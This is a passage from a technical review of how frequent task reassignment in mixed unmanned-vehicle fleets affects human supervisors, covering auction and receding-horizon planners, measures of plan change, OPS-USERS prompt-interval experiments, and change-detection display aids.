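Few mixed fleets meet those assumptions. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it circles while it waits. Suppose it flies a circle of one-kilometer radius centered five kilometers from a boat, and a rotary-wing aircraft hovers five kilometers from the same boat. The fixed-wing aircraft's distance from the boat varies between four and six kilometers, so the nearer aircraft changes twice in every circle. At 36 meters a second, a circle takes just under three minutes. If the boat is due for a return visit later and the planner assigns that visit to whichever aircraft is nearer, the assignment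 will change about every minute and a half until one aircraft leaves.

### Vehicles with different information

When messages go missing, two vehicles can each follow a sensible plan that conflicts with the other's. In the earlier auction, B holds task T4 with a bid of 30, and C's value for it is 24. If C loses contact and its software is set to treat silence as failure, C adds T4 to its own plan. When contact returns, B's higher bid wins and C releases the task. C's plan has changed twice, although neither vehicle's value for T4 has changed. Ten such interruptions in a ten-minute mission would cause 20 changes. The power-line drones in *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots* use a timer to prevent replanning when a drone drops out only briefly.

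Longer separations lead to larger conflicts. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated drones that deliver medicine and food across a field ten kilometers wide, with a radio range of only 250 meters. A typical mission with ten drones had about 15 contacts between pairs of drones, and half lasted 12 seconds or less. When separated groups have sent drones to the same task and then meet, ordinary consensus rules compare the current bids and ignore the effort each drone has already spent. A drone on its final approach can then lose its task to a slightly better bid and arrive too late for any other.

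Keeping the initial plan would be worse in this setting. When the drones used CBBA to agree on assignments once, with whatever contact they had at the start, and never changed them, they completed roughly 60 percent of the tasks that a drone could reach in time. Reapplying the same rules during the mission raised this by about ten percentage points. Liu and Zhang's method, which among other changes protects a drone's final approach, added another nine points. Reassigning tasks based on outdated information was therefore worthwhile overall, even though some of the reassignment was wasted.

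### Planning only a short way ahead

*Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments*, a 2004 master's thesis by Alighanbari at MIT, presents receding horizon task assignment, a short-horizon method fast enough for real-time use. A receding-horizon planner plans the next stretch of the mission, lets the vehicles begin it, and then plans again from their new positions. The plan can keep changing because more tasks come into range as the vehicles move.

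Suppose a drone has three targets. The left target is worth 10, and the near-right and far-right targets are worth 8 each. The left and near-right targets are each four minutes from the drone and 2.2 minutes from each other. The far-right target is 1.5 minutes beyond the near-right one, in the same direction. Every half-minute, the planner picks the route that collects the most value in the next five minutes. If routes tie, it picks the quicker one.

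| Time | Best route within five minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | 10 |
| 1 minute | Near right, far right | 16 |
| 1.5 minutes | Left, near right | 18 |
| 3 minutes | Left, near right, far right | 26 |

The drone starts toward the left target, turns right after a minute, and turns left again half a minute later. A planner that included all three targets from the start would have chosen the final route immediately, since it is the quickest way to visit them all. The detour adds only about nine seconds, but anyone watching the map would see the drone change direction twice for no apparent reason.

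Howard describes a robot that always moves to the neighboring square with the lowest danger score. From square A, the best neighbor is B, which scores 0.3 while the others score 0.9. From B, the best neighbor is A, which scores 0.1 while the others score 0.4. The robot switches between A and B forever because it plans only one step ahead and has no memory.

### Measuring how much a plan has changed

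The simplest measure of how much a plan changes is the share of tasks in the original plan that move to a different vehicle. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up mechanism and improved contract net protocol for the dynamic task planning*, call this the rate of scheme change and apply it to observation tasks shared among satellites, drones and airships. They compared five planning methods in a simulation that began with 40 tasks and added 30 to 50 more in each of six rounds.

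The new tasks forced some changes, but the methods differed widely in how many they made, and reassigning more tasks did not reliably lead to completing more. In the first round, an auction that assigned tasks one at a time reassigned 47 percent of the original tasks and completed 78 percent of all tasks. The study's proposed method, which auctions tasks in groups and seeks bids from neighboring vehicles first, reassigned 30 percent and completed 98 percent. A centralized optimizer reassigned 41 percent and completed every task.

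The rate of scheme change is a share of the original plan's tasks, so it can fall even when more tasks move. Under the group auction, it fell from 0.295 in the first round to 0.085 in the last, largely because the plan had grown. About 12 tasks moved in the first round and roughly 17 to 20 in the last, depending on whether the original plan includes tasks that no vehicle had room for. A supervisor would therefore have had more changes to follow in the last round.

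Other measures deal with the order and timing of tasks. Howard counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of steps into another (the edit distance), then divides by the length of the plan. Howard focuses mainly on edits to the first few steps, since these make a robot hesitate. Liu and Zhang count how often tasks change hands over a whole mission and measure how much flying distance the reassignments waste. Wasted distance has to be read alongside the number of completed tasks, because a fleet that never replans wastes none by definition.

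These measures can give conflicting results even for a very small plan. Suppose vehicle A is assigned tasks 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and vehicle B is assigned 4, 5 and 6. The table shows three possible changes.

| New plan | Tasks that change vehicle | Tasks that change place in the order | Edit distance ÷ plan length | Vehicles with a new next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal: A does 3, 2, 1 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2/6 | 1 of 2 |
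| Late exchange: A does 1, 2, 6 and B does 4, 5, 3 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2/6 | 0 of 2 |
| Delay: B starts five minutes late | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The reversal has a rate of scheme change of zero, but an operator would probably notice it first because vehicle A turns around on the map. The late exchange has the highest rate of scheme change but no visible effect until both vehicles have finished two tasks. The delay doesn't affect any of the four measures, and an operator would notice it only by watching the timeline or waiting for vehicle B to arrive somewhere.

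For a supervisor watching a map, the most useful changes to count are those to the next task or two. These can be rare even when the rest of the plan keeps changing. Bertuccelli and colleagues simulated three aircraft following cars around a city, with new flight paths every ten seconds. They reported that the aircraft's immediate plans changed little, although the cars kept moving. Their display faded the distant parts of each path to show that these were less certain.

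Later changes still matter when the operator is relying on a particular vehicle, for example because only A carries a camera suited to task 3.

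## Experiments on how often operators are asked to review a plan

Operators in the OPS-USERS testbed usually learn that a better plan exists when a prompt arrives, so researchers studying how much replanning a person can handle have mostly varied the time between prompts. Four experiments with the testbed address this question.

| Experiment | Operators | Missions per operator | When prompts came |
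|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 31 | three of 10 minutes | every 30, 45 or 120 seconds |
| High load | 31 | two of 10 minutes | every 30 or 45 seconds |
| Adjustable interval | 29 | three of 15 minutes | every 30, 45 or 120 seconds at first, then as the operator chose |
| Event-triggered prompts | 30 | two of 20 minutes | whenever a plan at least 5 percent better was available |

### Fixed intervals, and the people who ignored them

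In the fixed-interval experiment, each operator supervised one mission at each of the three intervals. The order varied between operators so that practice would not favor any one interval. The 2010 paper by Cummings and colleagues linked rapid replanning to high workload and poorer system performance. In a later summary, Clare and colleagues add that shorter prompt intervals raised utilization and that the operators' own performance also suffered. Cummings, Clare and Hart published a correction, *Erratum* (2010), in the journal's next issue, so the paper's detailed figures are best checked against it.

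These results describe the effects of how often the software prompted operators to review plans, which differed from how often they actually reviewed them. A cluster analysis of the operators' behavior identified nine "consenters", who reviewed plans when prompted. The other 22 were either "dissenters", who essentially ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed them some of the time.

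Some operators who ignored the prompts still opened the review screen on their own, and did so more often than they were prompted to. The 2010 paper reports that this raised their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Clare and colleagues recall that operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between reviews, and suggest boredom as a possible reason. An operator who opens the screen every 40 seconds in a mission with prompts every 120 seconds is working at close to the 45-second rate, although the mission is still classed under the 120-second interval.

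The consenters performed better than the others and had lower workload. This does not show that following the prompts helps, because the researchers did not assign people to be consenters but identified them afterwards from what they did. The consenters also played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles, which the 2010 paper links to poor performance.

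Operators could also keep to the prompts because they are already coping well and have time to answer, while those who have fallen behind on chat messages and target classification may miss some. Drug trials have the same difficulty, because patients who take every pill tend to differ from those who skip some, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the drug's effect. To find out whether keeping to the prompts helps, an experimenter could randomly choose some operators and let them open the review screen only when prompted.

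### Nine consenters and one obedient operator

In the later paper, Cummings and colleagues set aside the other 22 participants and examined what the nine consenters added to the planner's own work. For comparison, one additional person supervised 27 missions, nine at each interval, acting as a perfectly obedient operator. This person opened the review screen at every prompt, accepted the proposed plan (usually in less than half a second), and never created a search task. These missions therefore show roughly what the planner achieves on its own.

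The table gives the results. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and the paper treats values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator | Overall effect of the prompt interval |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | up to 30 percent more (*p* < 0.001) | not significant (*p* = 0.171) |
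| Targets found | over 20 percent more at every interval, up to 50 percent more (*p* < 0.001) | not significant (*p* = 0.628) |
| Hostile targets destroyed | no difference (*p* = 0.974) | not significant (*p* = 0.272) |

The consenters also made no measurable difference to tracking, which the planner already handled well. The vehicles tracked known targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. The armed aircraft followed simple rules once a target was marked hostile, so an operator had little to improve there either.

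The gain of up to 50 percent in targets found, the best-known result from this testbed, combines the effects of reviewing plans and creating search tasks. The consenters changed about 30 percent of the plans they reviewed and could also create search tasks to send vehicles to unsearched parts of the map, while the obedient operator did neither. The two effects can't be separated in this experiment, and the search tasks may account for most of the gain. The nine consenters were also the best performers among the 31, so the figure better shows what a good operator can add than what a typical one would.

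The effect of the interval is harder to interpret, because it was not significant overall for area searched or targets found, but some pairs of intervals differed. The consenters searched less area at 30 seconds than at 120 (*p* = 0.002) and found fewer targets (*p* = 0.046). Their results at 45 and 120 seconds were about the same.

The area searched in the obedient operator's missions also rose steadily as the interval lengthened. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to the delay in releasing new tasks, which left the vehicles more time to search. Prompts every 30 seconds may have taken the other operators' attention away from searching, but this would hardly have affected the obedient operator, whose job consisted of clicking on prompts.

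The obedient missions make it possible, at least in principle, to separate the two explanations. If frequent prompts also distracted people, a short interval should have hurt the consenters more than it hurt the obedient operator. A test for this kind of difference, called an interaction, found none for area searched (*p* = 0.501) or for targets found (*p* = 0.179). With only nine people, the test could have missed a moderate distraction effect, but these data give no evidence that 30-second prompts affected the consenters other than by releasing tasks sooner.

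The same interaction test also directly tests whether the human advantage in searching changed with the interval, and it gives little reason to think so. This weakens Cummings and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage disappears at long intervals. They based that conclusion on the consenters searching significantly more area than the obedient operator at 30 and 45 seconds but not at 120 (*p* = 0.411), a pattern that can easily arise by chance when the true advantage is the same at each interval.

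Utilization among the consenters did not differ significantly between intervals, though the difference was close to significance (*p* = 0.080). It averaged 44 percent, far below the 70 percent level associated with poorer performance, so this group's results can't show how frequent prompts affect an operator who is already overloaded.

The utilization analysis also seems to have treated each of the 27 missions as if a different person had supervised it, although nine people supervised three each. Its test has 24 degrees of freedom for error, a number that depends on how many observations are independent. Twenty-four is correct for 27 people measured once each, but nine people measured three times each would give 16.

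This mixes lasting differences between people with the random variation, which makes an effect of the interval harder to detect. A test that compared each person's three missions with one another might have found a significant effect on utilization. With nine separate people at each interval, a comparison of two intervals would need a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the paper's 7-percentage-point spread in utilization is a standard deviation, that is a difference of about 10 points. The comparison with the obedient operator may have the opposite problem, because three missions by one talented consenter are weaker evidence about people in general than one mission each by three consenters.

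### Busier missions

Frequent prompts might matter more when the operator has little time to spare. Clare describes an experiment with much busier missions than the one that used event-triggered prompts. There were 20 targets instead of 10, the vehicles moved five times as fast, and operators received 71 percent more chat messages. Required work, such as classifying targets and answering messages, took up about 45 percent of the operator's time, not counting time spent reviewing plans or creating search tasks.

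Each operator supervised one mission with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45 seconds. At the 30-second interval, average utilization stayed above 70 percent for almost the whole mission, while at the 45-second interval it exceeded 70 percent only briefly at the start. Performance did not differ significantly between the two, which Clare takes as support for the idea that interventions become less effective when workload is too high.

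The two conditions probably differed less than their prompt intervals did. Clare modeled how often operators opened the review screen, and reports the model's typical error both as a number of reviews and as a percentage. At the 30-second setting, the error was 0.245 reviews per two minutes, or 4.8 percent, which implies about five reviews every two minutes. The same calculation gives about four at the 45-second setting. Prompts alone would have produced four reviews at the 30-second setting and fewer than three at the 45-second setting. The experiment therefore seems to have compared a review every 24 seconds with one every 30 seconds.

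If a review takes ten seconds, one extra review every two minutes still adds about 8 percentage points to an operator's utilization, enough to raise it from 66 percent to 74. But this rise follows directly from counting review time as busy time, so it doesn't show that the operator had become busy enough for decision quality to fall.

Performance may have been equal because overload canceled the benefit of the extra reviews, as Clare suggests. The extra reviews may also have been useless because little had changed since the last one. Or there may have been a real difference that was too small to detect. Without a 120-second condition, the results can't show whether operators would have done better with far fewer prompts.

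Clare also built a computer simulation of operators and vehicles in which interventions become less effective as workload rises. The simulation reproduced the equal performance at the two intervals, which shows that overload could account for it. However, the simulation is not independent evidence that overload was the cause, because Clare fitted some of its parameters to the same missions. It also explained only about 37 percent of the variation in workload at the 30-second interval and 36 percent at the 45-second interval.

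This experiment and the fixed-interval one each used 31 people and ten-minute missions. Some people may have taken part in both, so it would be unsafe to treat the two groups as a single sample of 62.

### Letting operators choose the interval

Because many people had ignored the fixed-interval prompts, Clare and colleagues added a dial that let operators set their own prompt interval or turn the prompts off. Each of the 29 operators supervised three missions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

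Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and in those missions they changed the setting about 2.4 times on average. Two operators never used it. Operators made the most changes when the interval started at 120 seconds. On average, they shortened the interval from that start and lengthened it when it started at 30 or 45 seconds.

Even so, the average interval over a mission was shortest when the initial setting was 30 seconds and longest when it was 120 seconds (*p* < 0.001), and the final settings followed the same pattern (*p* = 0.041). Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that the initial setting influenced what operators thought was a suitable interval.

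The published figures suggest a simpler explanation. The table separates operators who moved the dial from those who did not. The last column is calculated from other figures in the paper and, like the paper's averages, excludes the four missions that ended with the prompts off.

| Starting interval | Operators who left the dial alone | Median final setting | Mean final setting | Mean final setting of those who moved the dial |
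|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 s | 71 s | about 105 s |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 s | 81 s | about 112 s |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 69 s | 94 s | about 83 s |

Among the operators who moved the dial, those who started at 30 or 45 seconds finished with longer intervals than those who started at 120, the reverse of what framing predicts. Individual settings varied so much that the differences in the last column may be due to chance, but these operators showed no sign of staying close to the starting value. Their average setting over the whole mission was also similar for all three starting values, at roughly 95 seconds, assuming the ten missions in which someone turned off the prompts were spread fairly evenly among them.

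The link to the starting value therefore seems to come mainly from people who never changed it. This fits an earlier conference abstract by Maere, Clare and Cummings, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which reports that operators favored particular intervals wherever they started. The default still matters to a designer, because operators left it unchanged throughout 33 of the 87 missions.

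The dial settings were also a poor indicator of how often operators reviewed plans. The average time between reviews did not differ significantly with the starting interval (*p* = 0.466). It varied more between operators after a 120-second start (standard deviation 13.0 seconds) than after a 30-second start (6.5 seconds), but the variation was small in both cases. Dial settings varied far more, with standard deviations of around 60 seconds, so operators who set very different intervals must have reviewed plans at broadly similar rates.

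The correlation between the chosen interval and the actual one was 0.325, although Clare and colleagues write that the two "aligned closely". The chosen interval therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how operators ranked on actual review frequency. It seems to have affected how often the alert sounded much more than how often operators looked at a plan.

### A puzzling effect on performance

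The starting interval was nevertheless strongly related to mission results. Missions that started at 30 seconds had the fewest targets found and the poorest tracking, and those that started at 45 seconds had the most hostile targets destroyed (all *p* < 0.001). Only the area searched did not differ significantly. Clare and colleagues conclude that even starting operators with prompts that come too often can lower performance.

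It is hard to see how the starting interval affected the number of hostile targets destroyed. It did not change how often operators reviewed plans or how heavy their workload was. The average interval they chose during the mission did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Yet by a standard measure of effect size, the starting interval accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in the ranking of missions by hostile targets destroyed. That is a large effect for a setting that operators changed in most missions.

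A difference between the missions themselves might explain these results. Clare and colleagues used a different scenario for each of an operator's three missions and describe the scenarios as similar in difficulty. They varied the order of the starting intervals but don't say whether they varied which scenario went with which interval. If the 30-second start always came with the same scenario, and that scenario's targets were harder to find, the results would look much like these. That would also explain why the number of targets found changed but the area searched did not. The same question applies to the fixed-interval experiment, which also used three different scenarios of similar difficulty.

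Different goals may also benefit from different rates of review. Maere and colleagues report that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. This makes sense if each approval sends the armed aircraft after hostile targets sooner and leaves fewer vehicles free for tracking. But different rates of review don't explain why the most targets were destroyed with the 45-second start, since the average rate was about the same for all three starts.

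Clare and colleagues compared the three starting intervals with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes that each group contains different people. The same 29 people appear in all three groups, so the usual choice would have been the Friedman test, which is designed for repeated measurements. Using the Kruskal–Wallis test on repeated measurements generally makes real differences harder to find. The strong differences in performance would therefore probably remain under the Friedman test, whatever caused them. The findings of no difference are less secure, including the important ones about workload and actual review rate.

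Utilization did not differ significantly between the three starts (*p* = 0.318), and operators rated their workload almost identically. Because workload had differed in the fixed-interval experiment, Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people keep their workload steady. But operators reviewed plans about equally often from all three starts, so one would expect similar workloads whether or not the dial was responsible. The two experiments also had different mission lengths. Sixteen of the 29 operators had taken part in an earlier experiment with the testbed, and they may have been better at pacing themselves. A direct test would give the dial to only half the operators.

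### When the best operators reviewed more often

The experiment with event-triggered prompts suggests a different conclusion. Clare grouped its 60 missions by how much area the vehicles had searched. In the 11 best missions, operators opened the review screen more often than in the 26 worst (*p* = 0.003), spent less time on each review (*p* = 0.022), and created more search tasks (*p* < 0.001). Their utilization was not significantly higher.

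These operators had more time than those in the high-load experiment. Their average utilization fell from about 60 percent at the start of a mission to about 30 percent by the end. Frequent reviews may be harmless or even useful when the operator has time for them and can finish each one quickly.

But the comparison doesn't show that reviewing more often improved the search. An operator who creates many search tasks has to open the review screen often to approve them, and the tasks themselves may have produced the better coverage. Clare also chose the groups by their results and then looked for differences in behavior, leaving out the 23 missions in the middle. When Clare grouped the same missions by targets found, the operators' behavior didn't differ significantly between groups.

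In a different simulation analyzed by Clare, teams of two people watched 24 search-and-rescue robots through their cameras and could take manual control of one robot at a time. Teams found the fewest victims in the missions with the least manual control, but the missions with the most manual control were no more successful than those with a moderate amount. Manual control had diminishing returns, as plan review did, but the two tasks are otherwise very different because an operator who is steering one robot can't easily watch the others.

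Some planners may also work better if the operator waits between interventions. Clare cites a 2012 study by Walker and colleagues that introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where a swarm performs better if the operator lets it settle before intervening again. In OPS-USERS the bidding settles quickly, but the vehicles take much longer to reach their tasks. An operator who approves a new task list every 20 seconds could turn an aircraft around repeatedly before it reaches a task. The 2010 paper may be partly describing this effect when it says that rapid replanning by operators limited the vehicles' performance.

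### How many prompts, and how much change

None of these experiments varied how much a plan changed independently of how often operators were prompted to review one. In the fixed-interval experiment, the two are connected because new tasks accumulate between prompts. A plan that arrives after 120 seconds may include several newly found targets, while one that arrives after 30 seconds may include one or none. Operators with the longer interval had fewer plans to review, but each plan probably differed more from the one before.

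The experimenters also did not report how often the vehicles exchanged approved tasks among themselves between prompts. The published results therefore do not show whether an operator with long gaps between prompts was watching a stable map or one on which the aircraft kept swapping tasks.

As a result, the harm that the 2010 paper found at fast rates could have come from the interruptions, from comparing plans, or from having to work out what the vehicles were doing after each change. If the interruptions caused it, a designer could make the alerts quieter or less frequent without changing the planner. But fewer alerts would help little if the harm came from the changes themselves, and the planner would have to keep more of the old plan each time.

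An experiment with four conditions could separate the effect of how often operators are prompted from the effect of how much the plan changes. Operators would receive prompts to review the plan every 30 or every 120 seconds. At each interval, half would work with a planner that reassigns tasks freely and half with one that keeps most assignments in place. New tasks would have to be released to the vehicles on the same schedule in all four conditions, since otherwise the longer interval would also give the vehicles more time to search.

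The operators' experience would also matter in such an experiment. Operators in the adjustable-interval study were 18 to 31 years old, and about a third had some military experience. They trained with a 20-minute tutorial and a ten-minute practice session. Operators in the fixed-interval study also had about 30 minutes of training, followed by missions in which they received only about five prompts at the 120-second setting. Someone who had supervised the same vehicles for months might compare two plans much faster or know which prompts are safe to ignore.

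## What changing plans do to situation awareness

Even an experienced operator works from a mental picture of the mission, such as the rotary-wing aircraft watching a boat while the fixed-wing aircraft searches the north. If the two aircraft swap jobs, that picture is wrong about what both are doing, and probably also about where each will be in a few minutes.

To restore situation awareness after a plan changes, the operator has to notice the change, work out what it means and revise their expectations about what will happen next. For example, an operator who sees the fixed-wing aircraft turn south but thinks the turn is part of its search will still expect it to cover the north.

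St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, explain why changes are hard to notice. Without help from the software, a person has to compare the display with their memory of it, and people remember few details that they weren't using at the time. If objects have moved, the person also has to match each one to its earlier position. Four vehicles of different types should be easy to match, but a reassignment changes a vehicle's destination, which may show on the map only as a turn.

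An alert about a plan change interrupts the operator's other work, and further changes can happen while the review screen hides the map. Swapping aircraft without an alert avoids the interruption, but the operator will misunderstand the situation until something exposes the mistake. If the command center asks how long the boat will stay under watch, the operator may confidently give a wrong answer based on the wrong aircraft's fuel.

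### Noticing changes on military displays

People often miss a large change in a scene if their attention was elsewhere when it happened. Psychologists call this change blindness. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) reports a test for it on a naval combat display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more tries to pick out the object that had changed. On 15 percent of the trials, they made three wrong choices and then did no better than random guessing.

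People are especially likely to miss a change that happens just as they finish another task. In Durlach and Chen's (2003) study of a digital display for the US Army, people noticed an icon change less than half the time when it happened just as a second task ended. A supervisor who has just approved a plan in OPS-USERS is in a similar position, because the vehicles start bidding on the new tasks as the review screen closes and the map returns.

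### A table of changes compared with instant replay

If people are poor at spotting changes, software could spot the changes for them or replay what they missed. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes compared these approaches. They asked 35 people to monitor a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning toward their ship. Each 15-minute scenario had about 36 such changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

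Each participant used one of five displays:

| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain map | Nothing | Slow reports and many misses |
| Basic replay | A replay from the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | Slower than the plain map, with no clear reduction in misses |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with red triangles on aircraft as they changed | Fewer misses than with basic replay |
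| Markers | Red triangles that stayed on the map until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
| Change table | A row for each change, with the time, the aircraft and a short description | Fastest reports, no misses and the fewest errors |

People with the change table, called CHEX (Change History Explicit), reported changes 57 percent faster than people with the plain map. They took 10 seconds on average to report changes that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with the plain map and 32 for people with basic replay. St. John and Smallman later wrote that people without any aid missed up to 48 percent of the changes that happened during interruptions, and 30 percent of those that happened while they were watching.

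Replay failed because people still had to spot the changes by eye, at high speed, while the live situation moved on. But participants used basic replay more than 30 times per scenario, and did not use it less as they gained experience. Choosing an aid by asking participants which one they liked might therefore have led a designer to the wrong choice.

The markers failed in a different way, because they showed participants which aircraft had changed but not how, and participants often guessed wrong. Highlighting a reassigned vehicle on the map would leave a supervisor with the same problem.

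This experiment suited the change table, because the participants' only job was to report changes and the table listed exactly those changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016) tested a change table with people who had other work to do. In its first experiment, 51 students defended a ship by classifying aircraft, judging how soon each threat would arrive and firing missiles. They also had to notice when an aircraft turned hostile. Students with the table missed 14.9 percent of these changes and students without it missed 13.2 percent, which was not a significant difference. The group with the table reported a higher mental load and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship.

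These students spent only about 2 percent of the time looking at the table. Eye tracking also showed that they were more likely than the other group to look at a changed aircraft, or its row in the table, and still fail to act. Drawing an operator's eye to a change is therefore not always enough to get them to act on it.

In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect changes. This time the table reduced misses, sped up detection and lowered reported mental load. That suggests the table failed in the first experiment mainly because of competing work, although the second experiment was also easier because the display showed each aircraft's threat level directly.

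The table's design may have contributed too. It logged all 33 changes in a scenario, only eight of which were critical, and added rows silently. The 2005 version listed only significant changes and sounded an alert for each. Like the students in the first experiment, an OPS-USERS operator has several jobs at once, so a complete log of vehicle swaps could easily do more harm than good.

### Returning to a group of unmanned aircraft

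Scott, Mercier and colleagues, in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a timeline of events with people who supervised four unmanned aircraft and revised their plans. Nine students each left the room six times, for about two minutes each time. Some had no aid when they returned. Others had a timeline with an icon for each event, and clicking on an icon showed the map as it was when the event happened. A third group had the timeline and could also play an animated replay.

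Participants with either aid detected 90 percent of the events that happened while they were away, compared with 75 percent for those without one. With only nine people in three groups, one attentive participant could account for much of this difference. The aids did not significantly change how quickly people recovered.

The timeline showed changes to the aircraft, such as a new route, as well as new targets and threats. Participants relied heavily on the target and threat icons before replanning, but they used the aircraft icons only to complete a report that the experimenters had requested. Several found the timeline cluttered, and Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the mission's goals. Under that recommendation, the timeline would usually omit a swap that leaves every target covered.

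A history can also help an operator predict what will happen next. In one of the experiment's problems, a threat area appeared on an aircraft's route and drifted south while the participant was away. Routing the aircraft north of the threat was better, but the participant couldn't tell this from the threat's current position alone.

The benefit was less clear in the next version. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) tested 12 people who each acted as the commander of a team operating unmanned aircraft. Half of them had a timeline, but only two people interacted with it. The timeline was on a tablet, and participants found it distracting to look back and forth between it and the large wall displays. Among participants with military training, those with the timeline took 25 seconds longer to recover from a one-minute interruption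 than those without. For the others, the difference was about one second. The overall effect on recovery time was not significant, and decisions tended to be slightly better with the timeline.

*Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) later found that a timeline on a peripheral display helped people in a similar mission recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. A timeline can therefore help, but whether it does seems to depend on where it is and what it includes.

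### Measuring awareness in swarms and robot teams

Most of these experiments measured whether people noticed or responded to changes, which is only part of situation awareness. A more direct method is to freeze the simulation, hide the display and ask the operator what is happening and what will happen next. Two recent studies used this method with groups of robots.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) had 31 people help 20 simulated robots find a target by steering them and marking hazards that the robots couldn't detect. People who scored higher on awareness questions also brought the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and remaining distance. This figure comes from the second of two rounds, which the researchers chose partly because its correlations were stronger, so it may overstate the link.

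Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. Wattearachchi and colleagues write that people with better measured awareness rated themselves higher, but they report a correlation of −0.51, which means the opposite if higher scores are better on both measures. Either way, self-ratings seem to be a poor substitute for asking people factual questions.

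The second study used larger fleets than OPS-USERS. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise autonomous building inspections on a three-dimensional miniature of the site, seen through a headset. The table gives the pilots' average scores on questions asked during the freezes, where 1 is perfect.

| Questions about | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
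|---|---|---|---|
| The drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The pilots therefore kept a fairly steady picture of the mission but lost track of the drones, although six people are too few for precise estimates. No question covered which drone was inspecting which part of a building, so the scores don't measure whether pilots noticed the swaps. One pilot said that a forecast of where each drone would go would show where to direct attention. Frequent reassignment would make such a forecast less useful.

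Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied the loss of a vehicle, a common reason for reallocating tasks. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and reported the color of the one that disappeared. They were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight drones or more since the previous clip. When it had shrunk by only two, they tended to report a higher workload than is normal for a swarm of that size. The drones had no tasks, so the experiment did not measure how well people follow the reassignments after a loss.

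Research on allocation algorithms does count reassignments, but as a burden on the vehicles. In the simulations in *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026), the proposed method needed about 4 reallocations, compared with 7 to 15 for simpler methods. The paper treats the lower number as a saving in coordination and battery power.

None of these experiments both varied how often vehicles exchanged tasks and measured what the operator knew, so applying their results to frequently changing plans is an inference.

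A rough calculation shows how much the frequency of swaps could matter. In the 2005 experiment, people with the plain map took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching. Suppose an operator takes that long to notice each swap, and that swaps happen at random times. At least one recent swap will then be missing from the operator's picture for this share of the mission:

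share of time = 1 − *e*^(−17 ÷ average seconds between swaps)

This is about 3 percent of the time with one swap every ten minutes, 25 percent with one a minute, and 82 percent with one every ten seconds. The true figures could be higher, because the 17-second average leaves out changes that people never reported. They could also be lower, because four vehicles are easier to watch than 50 aircraft, and because an operator who misses a swap has a correct picture again if the two aircraft swap back.

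### What to show the operator

Because churn often reverses itself, a display should show the net change since the operator last looked. If a planner kept switching between two equally good plans, as in the earlier example, a log of every switch could gain 30 entries a minute, while a comparison with the assignments the operator last saw would show one difference or none. OPS-USERS could save the assignments when the review screen opens and mark any differences when the map returns.

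Marking changes on the map adds clutter. St. John and Smallman report that people took 29 percent longer to find critical changes when the changed aircraft were circled than when a table listed the changes. But in a different task, people did better when new messages appeared on the map and older ones were hidden. Marks therefore seem most useful just after an interruption, provided they disappear once the operator has dealt with them.

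Grouping related changes also reduces clutter. When two aircraft exchange tasks, one line can describe the exchange, whereas the table in *Supporting dynamic change detection* used a separate line for every detail that changed. Grouping adds a short delay, since the software can't identify which changes belong together until the bidding settles. The operator may also need an extra click to see the details.

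A history of changes is useful when the operator needs to know how a situation developed, but it takes up screen space, and reading it takes attention away from the map. The experiments with busy operators suggest keeping it short, close to the map and limited to changes that affect the mission's goals. This filter can leave out something important, such as the departure of the only aircraft with a suitable camera, so the operator should be able to open the full list.

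The case for giving a reason is more indirect, because none of these experiments tested explanations of why a plan had changed. They show that people need to know what changed as well as where. A few words such as "low fuel" could help operators with the next step, working out what the change means, but would give them more to read. A short reason may also explain only part of a reassignment. When B took task T1 from A in the earlier auction, "B is now better placed for T1" would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have explained why C had taken over T4.

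## What changing plans do to trust

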